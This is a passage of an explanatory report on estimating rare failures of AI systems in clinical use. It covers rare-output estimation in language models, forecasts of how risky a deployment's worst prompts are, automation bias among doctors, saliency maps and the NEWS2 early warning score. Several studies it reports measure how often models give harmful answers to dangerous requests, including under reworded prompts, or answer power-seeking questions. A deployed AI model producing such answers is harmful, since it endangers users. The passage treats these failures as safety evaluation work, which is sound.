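| 10% | 29 | 2,900 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 30,000 | about 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 300,000 | about 30 million |

A 0.1% limit on silent failures is reasonable. A system that gets 1% of its edge cases wrong and flags nine out of ten of those errors has a silent failure rate of 0.1%.

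These numbers also assume that the system has no failures during the test. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,700 edge cases to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. A good system can easily fail the test that allows none. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without a failure.

Searching old records for a diagnosis is much cheaper than screening, but it finds only the patients whom doctors diagnosed correctly. It leaves out the cases that doctors missed, which may be the hardest for a model too. Synthetic cases, such as those that Pias and colleagues built, cost even less. A failure rate measured on them applies to the process that generated them, and how well it applies to real patients is a matter of judgment.

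### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Some researchers try to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by ordinary testing. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small language models with one, two and four layers. They generated eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and asked how often each model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next.

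"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares methods for estimating how often a model outputs a particular token on randomly drawn inputs. It tests them on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each input distribution. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so random sampling would usually fail to produce the token even once.

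The first approach is importance sampling. It draws inputs from an altered recipe that makes the rare output common, then corrects for the change:

estimate = average of [original probability of the input ÷ altered probability of the input], counting 0 whenever the output doesn't occur

Suppose the altered recipe makes every triggering input 100,000 times as likely, and 100 of 1,000 samples produce the output. Each of those 100 counts as 1/100,000, so the estimate is 100 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. To find inputs worth sampling, Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the target token's score.

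The second approach, activation extrapolation, does not require an input that triggers the target token. Its best version records the activations just before the output, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

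Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat random sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding at least one input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton note that this would be hopeless for a model that computes a cryptographic hash, because nobody can work out which input produces a given hash. The probability of any given hash is still easy to estimate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found the same weakness on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no trigger and so estimated a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected for zeros with an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

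Parulekar and Liu's alternative estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one in ten of the activations that reach each of six successive levels gets past it, the event has a probability of one in a million, but each stage is common enough to measure. Their method was usually more accurate than activation extrapolation, though its errors varied more from token to token. When they penalized underestimates heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. A hospital worried about missed failures might prefer that bias.

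ARC, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to estimate outputs without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports large efficiency gains, but for untrained networks with random weights.

Other work has moved from single tokens to whole answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. They change the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

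When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testers who see a safe answer to one phrasing learn little about how the model will answer the next user's phrasing.

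The method requires access to the model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a different method that needs only the model's answers, and they tested it on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured the probability of extremely long or repetitive output in response to artificial prompts, and they caution that these probabilities do not estimate how often such output occurs in real use.

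### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

A test prompt may produce a safe answer and still have, for example, a 2% chance of producing a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test to predict the highest value in a much larger deployment.

The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. In a hypothetical example, each tenfold increase in rarity raises the score by 0.69.

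| Share of prompts at or above this risk | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.08 | 0.03% | Test of 1,000 prompts |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.39 | 1.8% | Test of 1,000 prompts |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.69 | 13.5% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 36.8% | Forecast |

The test may contain no actual failure, but the forecast for a deployment with 100,000 prompts includes a prompt that fails more than a third of the time. Small risks can also add up without such a prompt. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

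Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous substances and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. For the dangerous requests, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

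Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source and did not study distribution shift. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, showed that the forecast can be far too low when a risky kind of input is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, because the line used for the forecast then describes only the other inputs. They also tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic. Their forecast of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven.

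To remedy this, they fine-tuned the model itself to reduce the forecast's error, allowing the training to lower risk scores but not raise them. This cut the squared error by factors of about 60 in a password-guarding game and 14 in a maze with rare traps. Someone still has to include the rare inputs in the training data, so the method can't make a model predictable on a disease nobody thought of.

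None of these studies estimated how often a model gives a wrong diagnosis, treatment or legal answer. Angell and colleagues came closest by estimating how often two models made things up in reply to 20 leading questions, and they mention medicine and law only as areas for future work. The main obstacle is checking answers. A program can search a reply for a dangerous ingredient, but recognizing a wrong diagnosis requires knowing the right one for each patient. Wu and Hilton's methods also need a formula for the inputs, and there is none for the patients who arrive at a hospital.

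Jones and colleagues' method would be easier to adapt. A hospital could take patients with known diagnoses, record the probability the model assigns to wrong answers for each, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. The forecast might show that confident errors are likely among the next 100,000 patients even if the test had none. But Schwarzer and Niekum's results suggest that the forecast would probably be too low if the test included no patients with the rare disease that causes those errors.

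## What human reviewers catch, with and without explanations

Decision support relies on human reviewers to judge the cases a model flags as doubtful and to reject wrong answers that carry no warning. Automation bias, first described in aviation, makes reviewers less likely to reject those wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines it as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

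Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
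|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so some of the errors might have happened anyway.

### Trained doctors and flawed advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by AI. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of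 the cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three doctors scored each answer's possible diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

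Those averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, and all six cases were about equally hard, the doctors with flawed advice got the first diagnosis right in about 62% of the altered cases. Some of these doctors had probably not looked at the advice.

The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure a baseline, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

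Clinicians' own confidence is also a poor indicator of when a support tool is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't vary with the tool's accuracy.

### Errors in discharge summaries

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own errors. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a trial, posted on medRxiv, in which the errors were the model's own. Researchers in a children's emergency department randomized 153 children to a discharge summary assembled from standard templates or one drafted by a language model, and 117 completed the trial. Clinicians reviewed all 58 AI drafts and edited 48.

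Clinicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. For example, a doctor might write "RA" for "room air" and the draft might say "rheumatoid arthritis". Doctors notice an unsupported statement because they don't remember it, but a wrong expansion appears where they expect to see something. An auditor who only counted edits would have seen that clinicians changed 83% of the drafts and might have concluded that review was working. Yesil recommends comparing the original drafts with the final records instead.

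None of the 117 final records contained a seriously consequential discrepancy. But with only 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate among them could still be as high as about 5%.

### How a saliency map is made

Reviewers might catch more errors if they could see what an answer was based on. For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heat map over the picture showing which areas contributed most to the output. If software reports a pneumothorax and the map highlights a chest drain, the reviewer has a reason to distrust the result. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

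Grad-CAM is a common way to make such a map. A network's last layers divide the image into a coarse grid and compute features for each square. Grad-CAM weights each feature by how strongly it raises the score of the predicted class. It then adds up the weighted features in each square, replaces negative totals with zero, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

| Part of the image | Feature 1 (weight 2) | Feature 2 (weight −1) | Weighted sum | Value on the map |
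|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper lung | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower lung | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Heart | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Corner | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In many image networks, the class score is the average of these weighted sums, here 1.5, plus a constant. The map shows where the evidence lies, but it contains the same evidence as the score, so it can't independently confirm the score. Unlike the activation swaps in causal analysis, making the map doesn't test what happens when something inside the network changes.

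### Clinicians shown a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians reject bad AI advice. They surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw AI predictions with heat maps and 231 saw predictions alone. For each of nine cases of acute respiratory failure, the clinicians estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as the cause.

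Some predictions came from a model with reasonable accuracy. Others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
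| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, but HealthDay (2023) reports that this difference was not statistically significant. For the model biased by age, the maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which could have revealed the bias. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the map and what it implies about the model.

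Saliency maps add little to good predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the further increase from the map was not statistically significant.

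### Do the maps of wrong answers look wrong?

Jabbour's biased models produced maps that pointed to visibly irrelevant places. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined whether the maps for ordinary errors do the same. They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The test set had 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network classified up to 12 findings per X-ray, such as an enlarged heart, as present or absent, for a total of 303,768 decisions.

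Moving to a new hospital changed which errors the networks made. DenseNet found 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one case in 121. It still usually ranked X-rays with edema above those without (AUROC 0.83), so most of the loss came from a threshold that was too high for the new hospital. ViT found no edema at Stanford, but the share of atelectasis cases (partial collapse of the lung) it found rose from 49.5% to 70.0%. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds with local cases before use. If software shows heat maps only for the findings it reports, reviewers have no heat map to check when it misses a case of edema.

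Grad-CAM maps often highlighted the wrong place even when the finding was real. On 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had outlined, the brightest point of the map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for ViT. Other radiologists, asked to mark one representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time. So a reader who rejected every finding with a misplaced map would reject many correct ones.

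To test the maps as a warning, the researchers needed a number for how plausible each one was. They used the concentration of the highlighting on the chest:

enrichment = share of the highlighting inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

Enrichment is the percentage of the highlighting that falls on the chest, divided by the percentage of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers 55% of the image and contains 88% of the highlighting, enrichment is 1.6. Highlighting spread evenly over the whole image gives 1. DenseNet's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and incorrect reports.

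The researchers then built a failure detector from two signals. The first was the network's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the reporting threshold. The second was how well its outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image agreed. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment. The table gives AUROCs for detecting failures among the findings the networks reported. Between 47% and 66% of those findings were wrong, depending on the network and site.

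| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet: confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet: enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| ViT: enrichment alone | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| DenseNet: change from adding enrichment to the detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| ViT: change from adding enrichment to the detector | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

The 95% intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. Results were similar for maps also made with LIME, which hides parts of the image and records how the output changes, and SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution by comparison with background images.

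In the Hanoi column, enrichment was informative by itself but made DenseNet's detector worse. At the NIH, among reports with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentration was instead a sign that a report was correct, so the detector adjusted its predictions in the wrong direction.

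Chapagai and colleagues think the mix of findings explains much of this reversal. Within a single finding, enrichment was close to useless at both hospitals. But some findings produce more concentrated maps than others, and if reports of those findings are mostly wrong at one hospital and mostly right at another, the overall relation changes sign. The NIH labels may also have contributed. Software had extracted them from written reports, so some reports counted as wrong there were probably right.

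Refitting the detector with local labels raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for ViT at Stanford, but didn't significantly improve the detection of wrong reports anywhere. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than true negatives because the network had detected some evidence in the chest, but not enough to cross the threshold. A hospital with enough labeled cases to exploit this pattern could reset the threshold with them instead.

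Enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility because a map that highlights the wrong lung scores as high as one that highlights the correct one, a difference a radiologist would notice. The test shows that confident false reports, like correct ones, are usually based on evidence inside the chest. It didn't measure how many errors radiologists would catch with the maps, because none took part.

### Explanations in words

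Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which a doctor can check against the patient's history. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats, with its errors left in.

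| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think this format helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right. The last column doesn't support that explanation well, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for this still favored the step-by-step format, but the advantage was not significant in cases where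 all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, so the figures for wrong advice depend heavily on those few cases.

The ranked lists had a much larger effect, in the wrong direction. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors give less thought to diagnoses missing from it. Patients with rare diseases are the most likely to have a diagnosis that isn't on the list. Conformal prediction also produces lists, which might mislead doctors in the same way.

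### Directing attention to doubtful cases

Confidence scores can help a reviewer decide where to look. In Hanoi, DenseNet reported 1,160 findings, and 56.6% of them were wrong. The error rate was 42.1% in the half with the highest confidence and 50.3% in the half with the highest enrichment. By these figures, a radiologist who checked only the less confident half would see about 412 of the 656 wrong findings and leave the other 244 unchecked. That is 63% of the wrong findings, compared with the 50% expected from checking a random half.

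The radiologist would still have to recognize the errors. The six pathology slides on which both a model and its reviewers missed cancers all had low confidence scores.

A more conspicuous warning seems to help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations again contained significant planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families, so it didn't depend on ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer.

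Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The same doctors saw both the traffic light and the benchmark figure, so the trial can't separate the two effects. The planted errors may also have made the rating look better than it would in a clinic. The three rating models didn't help create those errors, so they had a good chance of recognizing them, but models often make the same natural mistakes and could miss them in each other's answers.

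## Simpler systems whose limits are known

Reviewers judge a complex model's answers one at a time, often without knowing where the model tends to go wrong. With a simpler system, people can work out in advance much of where it will fail. They may be able to read every rule or list the output for every combination of inputs. The developers may also list the cases the system is not meant for. Sometimes a system's behavior can be proved mathematically. For example, Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of some networks falls to an even split between the possible answers far from the training data.

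Such a system can still fail silently. Its advantage is that someone can find many of the failures before a patient does.

### The National Early Warning Score

British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score to spot patients who are getting worse. The current version, NEWS2, comes from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). According to *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI*, every ambulance trust in England and 76% of acute hospital trusts use it. A nurse takes six measurements, notes whether the patient needs extra oxygen, and adds up the points from the college's one-page chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

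| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | up to 8, or 25 and over |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% and over | 94–95% | 92–93% | up to 91% |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | up to 90, or 220 and over |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | up to 40, or 131 and over |
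| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 and over | up to 35.0 |

At a total of 1 to 4, a nurse decides whether the patient needs anything more. A total of 5 or 6, or a lower total that includes 3 points for any one measurement, calls for an urgent review by a clinician trained to assess acute illness. A total of 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

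| Measurement | 8 a.m. | Points | Noon | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 16 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | 2 litres per minute | 2 | 10 litres per minute | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 130 | 0 | 112 | 0 |
| Pulse | 92 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.0 | 0 | 38.0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | | 4 |

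By noon every measurement except consciousness has worsened and the patient needs five times as much oxygen, but the total is still 4, which triggers no urgent review. The total hasn't changed because extra oxygen counts only as yes or no, and each of the other measurements stayed within its scoring band.

The bands allow 5 × 4 × 2 × 5 × 6 × 2 × 5 = 12,000 combinations. Only 200 have a total below 5 and no single score of 3, so a hospital could print all 200 and ask a doctor which ones look unsafe. The doctor would also have to consider the different values that each band groups together, such as 2 and 10 litres of oxygen. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine learning model for the same task that has 97 inputs. Even with only two bands per input, eCARTv5 would have about 1.6 × 10²⁹ combinations.

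The chart's total also provably never falls when a reading gets worse, because moving a measurement further from its normal band never lowers its points, and the total is the sum of those points. The logistic regression that Pias and colleagues tested on intensive-care records lacked this property.

### Written exclusions

The Royal College of Physicians rules out NEWS2 for children under 16 and pregnant women, because their bodies respond differently to acute illness. It advises caution with spinal cord injuries, which can disturb pulse, temperature and blood pressure. The college deliberately left age, pain, urine output and other illnesses, including a weakened immune system, out of the score. It left out urine output, for example, because staff often can't measure it at a first assessment.

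Patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, who retain too much carbon dioxide, are scored on a separate oxygen scale. Too much oxygen can harm them, so their target saturation is 88–92%, and a reading of 90% scores 0 instead of the usual 3. Staff may use this scale only after a blood test has confirmed the condition.

In its *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020), the college also tells staff what to do when data are missing. Those without the right equipment should record the score as incomplete and consider responding at a lower total. Those who have the equipment but still can't get a reading should respond immediately.

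Staff don't always follow written limits. According to the same guidance, they often use the special oxygen scale for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) who have no evidence of carbon dioxide retention. The problem persisted, and in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Della Calvey Prevention of future deaths report* (2026), a coroner wrote that it was not unusual for staff to lower the scores of COPD patients whose normal oxygen levels they didn't know. The woman in that case was advised not to go to hospital, stayed at home and died of an infection six days later. The coroner found that she should have gone to hospital but could not conclude that this would probably have saved her.

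InquestIQ's *Dhananji Dona* reproduces another coroner's report, about a woman who died of sepsis in October 2024. Her hospital was supposed to use the version of the score for pregnant women throughout the building but did not. Witnesses at the inquest said earlier diagnosis and treatment would have saved her.

The list of exclusions can also be incomplete. *Utilisation of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* cites a study by Alhmoud and colleagues in which NEWS2 predicted early deterioration poorly in patients with cardiovascular disease, a very large group that the college does not exclude.

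### Deteriorations that NEWS2 misses

In *Physiological deterioration prior to in-hospital cardiac arrest*, Gonem, Draicchio and colleagues (2024) reviewed 374 cardiac arrests at two Nottingham hospitals. Three doctors looked at the vital signs from the 24 hours before each arrest without using the NEWS2 score. They judged that 126 patients had needed an urgent assessment, and NEWS2 had not triggered one for 20 of these (16%). In half of the 20 cases, the main sign was a new or rising need for oxygen, as in the invented pneumonia case. The reviewers knew that every patient later had a cardiac arrest, which may have made the earlier signs look clearer than they were.

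Staff assessed 84% of the patients for whom NEWS2 triggered and 65% of those for whom it did not. Gonem and colleagues suggest that a low score may have falsely reassured staff, although the patients NEWS2 missed may also have looked less ill.

The oxygen problem had been visible in the chart from the start, but it became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Early warning scores to detect deterioration in COVID-19 inpatients*, from England's health safety investigators (HSIB), describes a patient whose oxygen saturation fell sharply within half an hour while the NEWS2 score stayed the same. Staff were slow to call for help. In April 2020 the college warned that any increase in a COVID-19 patient's oxygen needs should prompt a call to a clinician competent to decide on their care. It repeats the warning on its page *The National Early Warning Score*. Because people could read the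 rule, they could correct it with one sentence and no retraining, but only after someone had looked for the problem.

Even a sensible correction to a score needs testing. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* evaluated NEWS2, which has a special oxygen scale for patients at risk of carbon dioxide retention, on 48,898 admissions of such patients. NEWS2 predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.881 for the original NEWS. The comparison did not measure whether the scale achieved its main purpose, which was to stop staff from giving these patients too much oxygen.

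### Rudin's argument and the asthma example

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of adding explanations to models they can't. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. An explanation can also leave out important information. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

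Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to do so themselves, and many may not know that they need to. With a readable model, they could see what it leaves out. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. According to Rudin, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests just as accurately.

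*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known medical example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model was a set of readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had lowered their death rate. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, they would have missed the treatment that lowered their risk.

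A neural network was more accurate, but it had learned from the same records and probably contained the same pattern, along with others that nobody could read. The researchers therefore decided not to use it on patients. Caruana and colleagues later used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs. A doctor can inspect the asthma term and correct it without changing the others.

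Ordinary testing would not have exposed this error, because patients with asthma in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. A confidence score would not have exposed it either, because the data supported the prediction. To find the error, someone had to read the rule and know how hospitals treat asthma.

### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and researchers gained more by reading the results and correcting the data.

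*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six early warning scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the northeastern United States. Of these patients, 4.6% deteriorated, meaning that they died on a ward or moved from it to intensive care. The table shows five of the scores. The researchers set each score's threshold so that it raised false alarms about as often per reading as a NEWS score of 7.

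| Score | AUROC | Patients with an alert | Deteriorating patients caught | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 (machine learning) | 0.895 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index (proprietary) | 0.828 | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index (proprietary) | 0.808 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |

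NEWS, which a nurse can calculate on paper, performed better than the Epic index, the most widely available of the AI scores, but clearly worse than eCART. The warning times partly reflect the share of deteriorating patients each score detected, because a missed patient counted as zero hours of warning. The Rothman Index missed more than half of these patients, so its median warning time was necessarily zero.

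At a lower threshold, the main drawback of the simpler system, NEWS, was false alarms. It caught 66 more deteriorating patients than eCART but raised alerts on 41,540 more people. A busy team that starts to ignore alerts could easily lose the benefit of detecting those 66 patients.

Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART, and Edelson owns shares in the company behind it. Their later study of 1,769,461 admissions at 21 hospitals found a similar gap, with an AUROC of 0.834 for eCARTv5 and 0.766 for NEWS. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning was 5 hours for eCARTv5 and 3 for NEWS. When eCARTv5 ran live on 205,946 further admissions, its AUROC was 0.828. Other researchers have also found an advantage for complex models. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review of six studies in which statistical and machine learning models averaged 0.80 and point scores 0.73.

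These results do not refute Rudin, because eCART differs from NEWS in more than readability. It has many more inputs, including the highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure of the past day. It also uses the percentage of oxygen a patient receives, which NEWS reduces to yes or no. A fair test would give a readable model the same 97 inputs. The closest comparison in the later study is with an older version of eCART based on logistic regression, which scored 0.775, but that version also differs from eCARTv5 in other ways.

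The evidence on the Epic index is mixed. Edelson and colleagues note that it appeared to outperform NEWS in two of three earlier studies, which defined deterioration differently. A less accurate score can still be useful if staff act on it. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that deaths fell by 18% when a hospital group connected the index to automatic emergency calls. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes the same result more cautiously, as an association. The review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* found only low-certainty evidence that using NEWS or NEWS2 reduces deaths, and the apparent benefit came from uncontrolled before-and-after studies.

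### Whether users notice a readable model's mistakes

A clinician in the middle of a shift has less time to study a model than the researchers in the asthma example had. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether a readable model helps people who have little time to study it. In four experiments, 3,800 people without special training predicted the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, but only some also saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight features.

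In the first experiment, the last two apartments were edge cases with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were far too high. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw only the results of an eight-feature model. People who saw either formula also corrected the bad predictions less than people who saw no formula.

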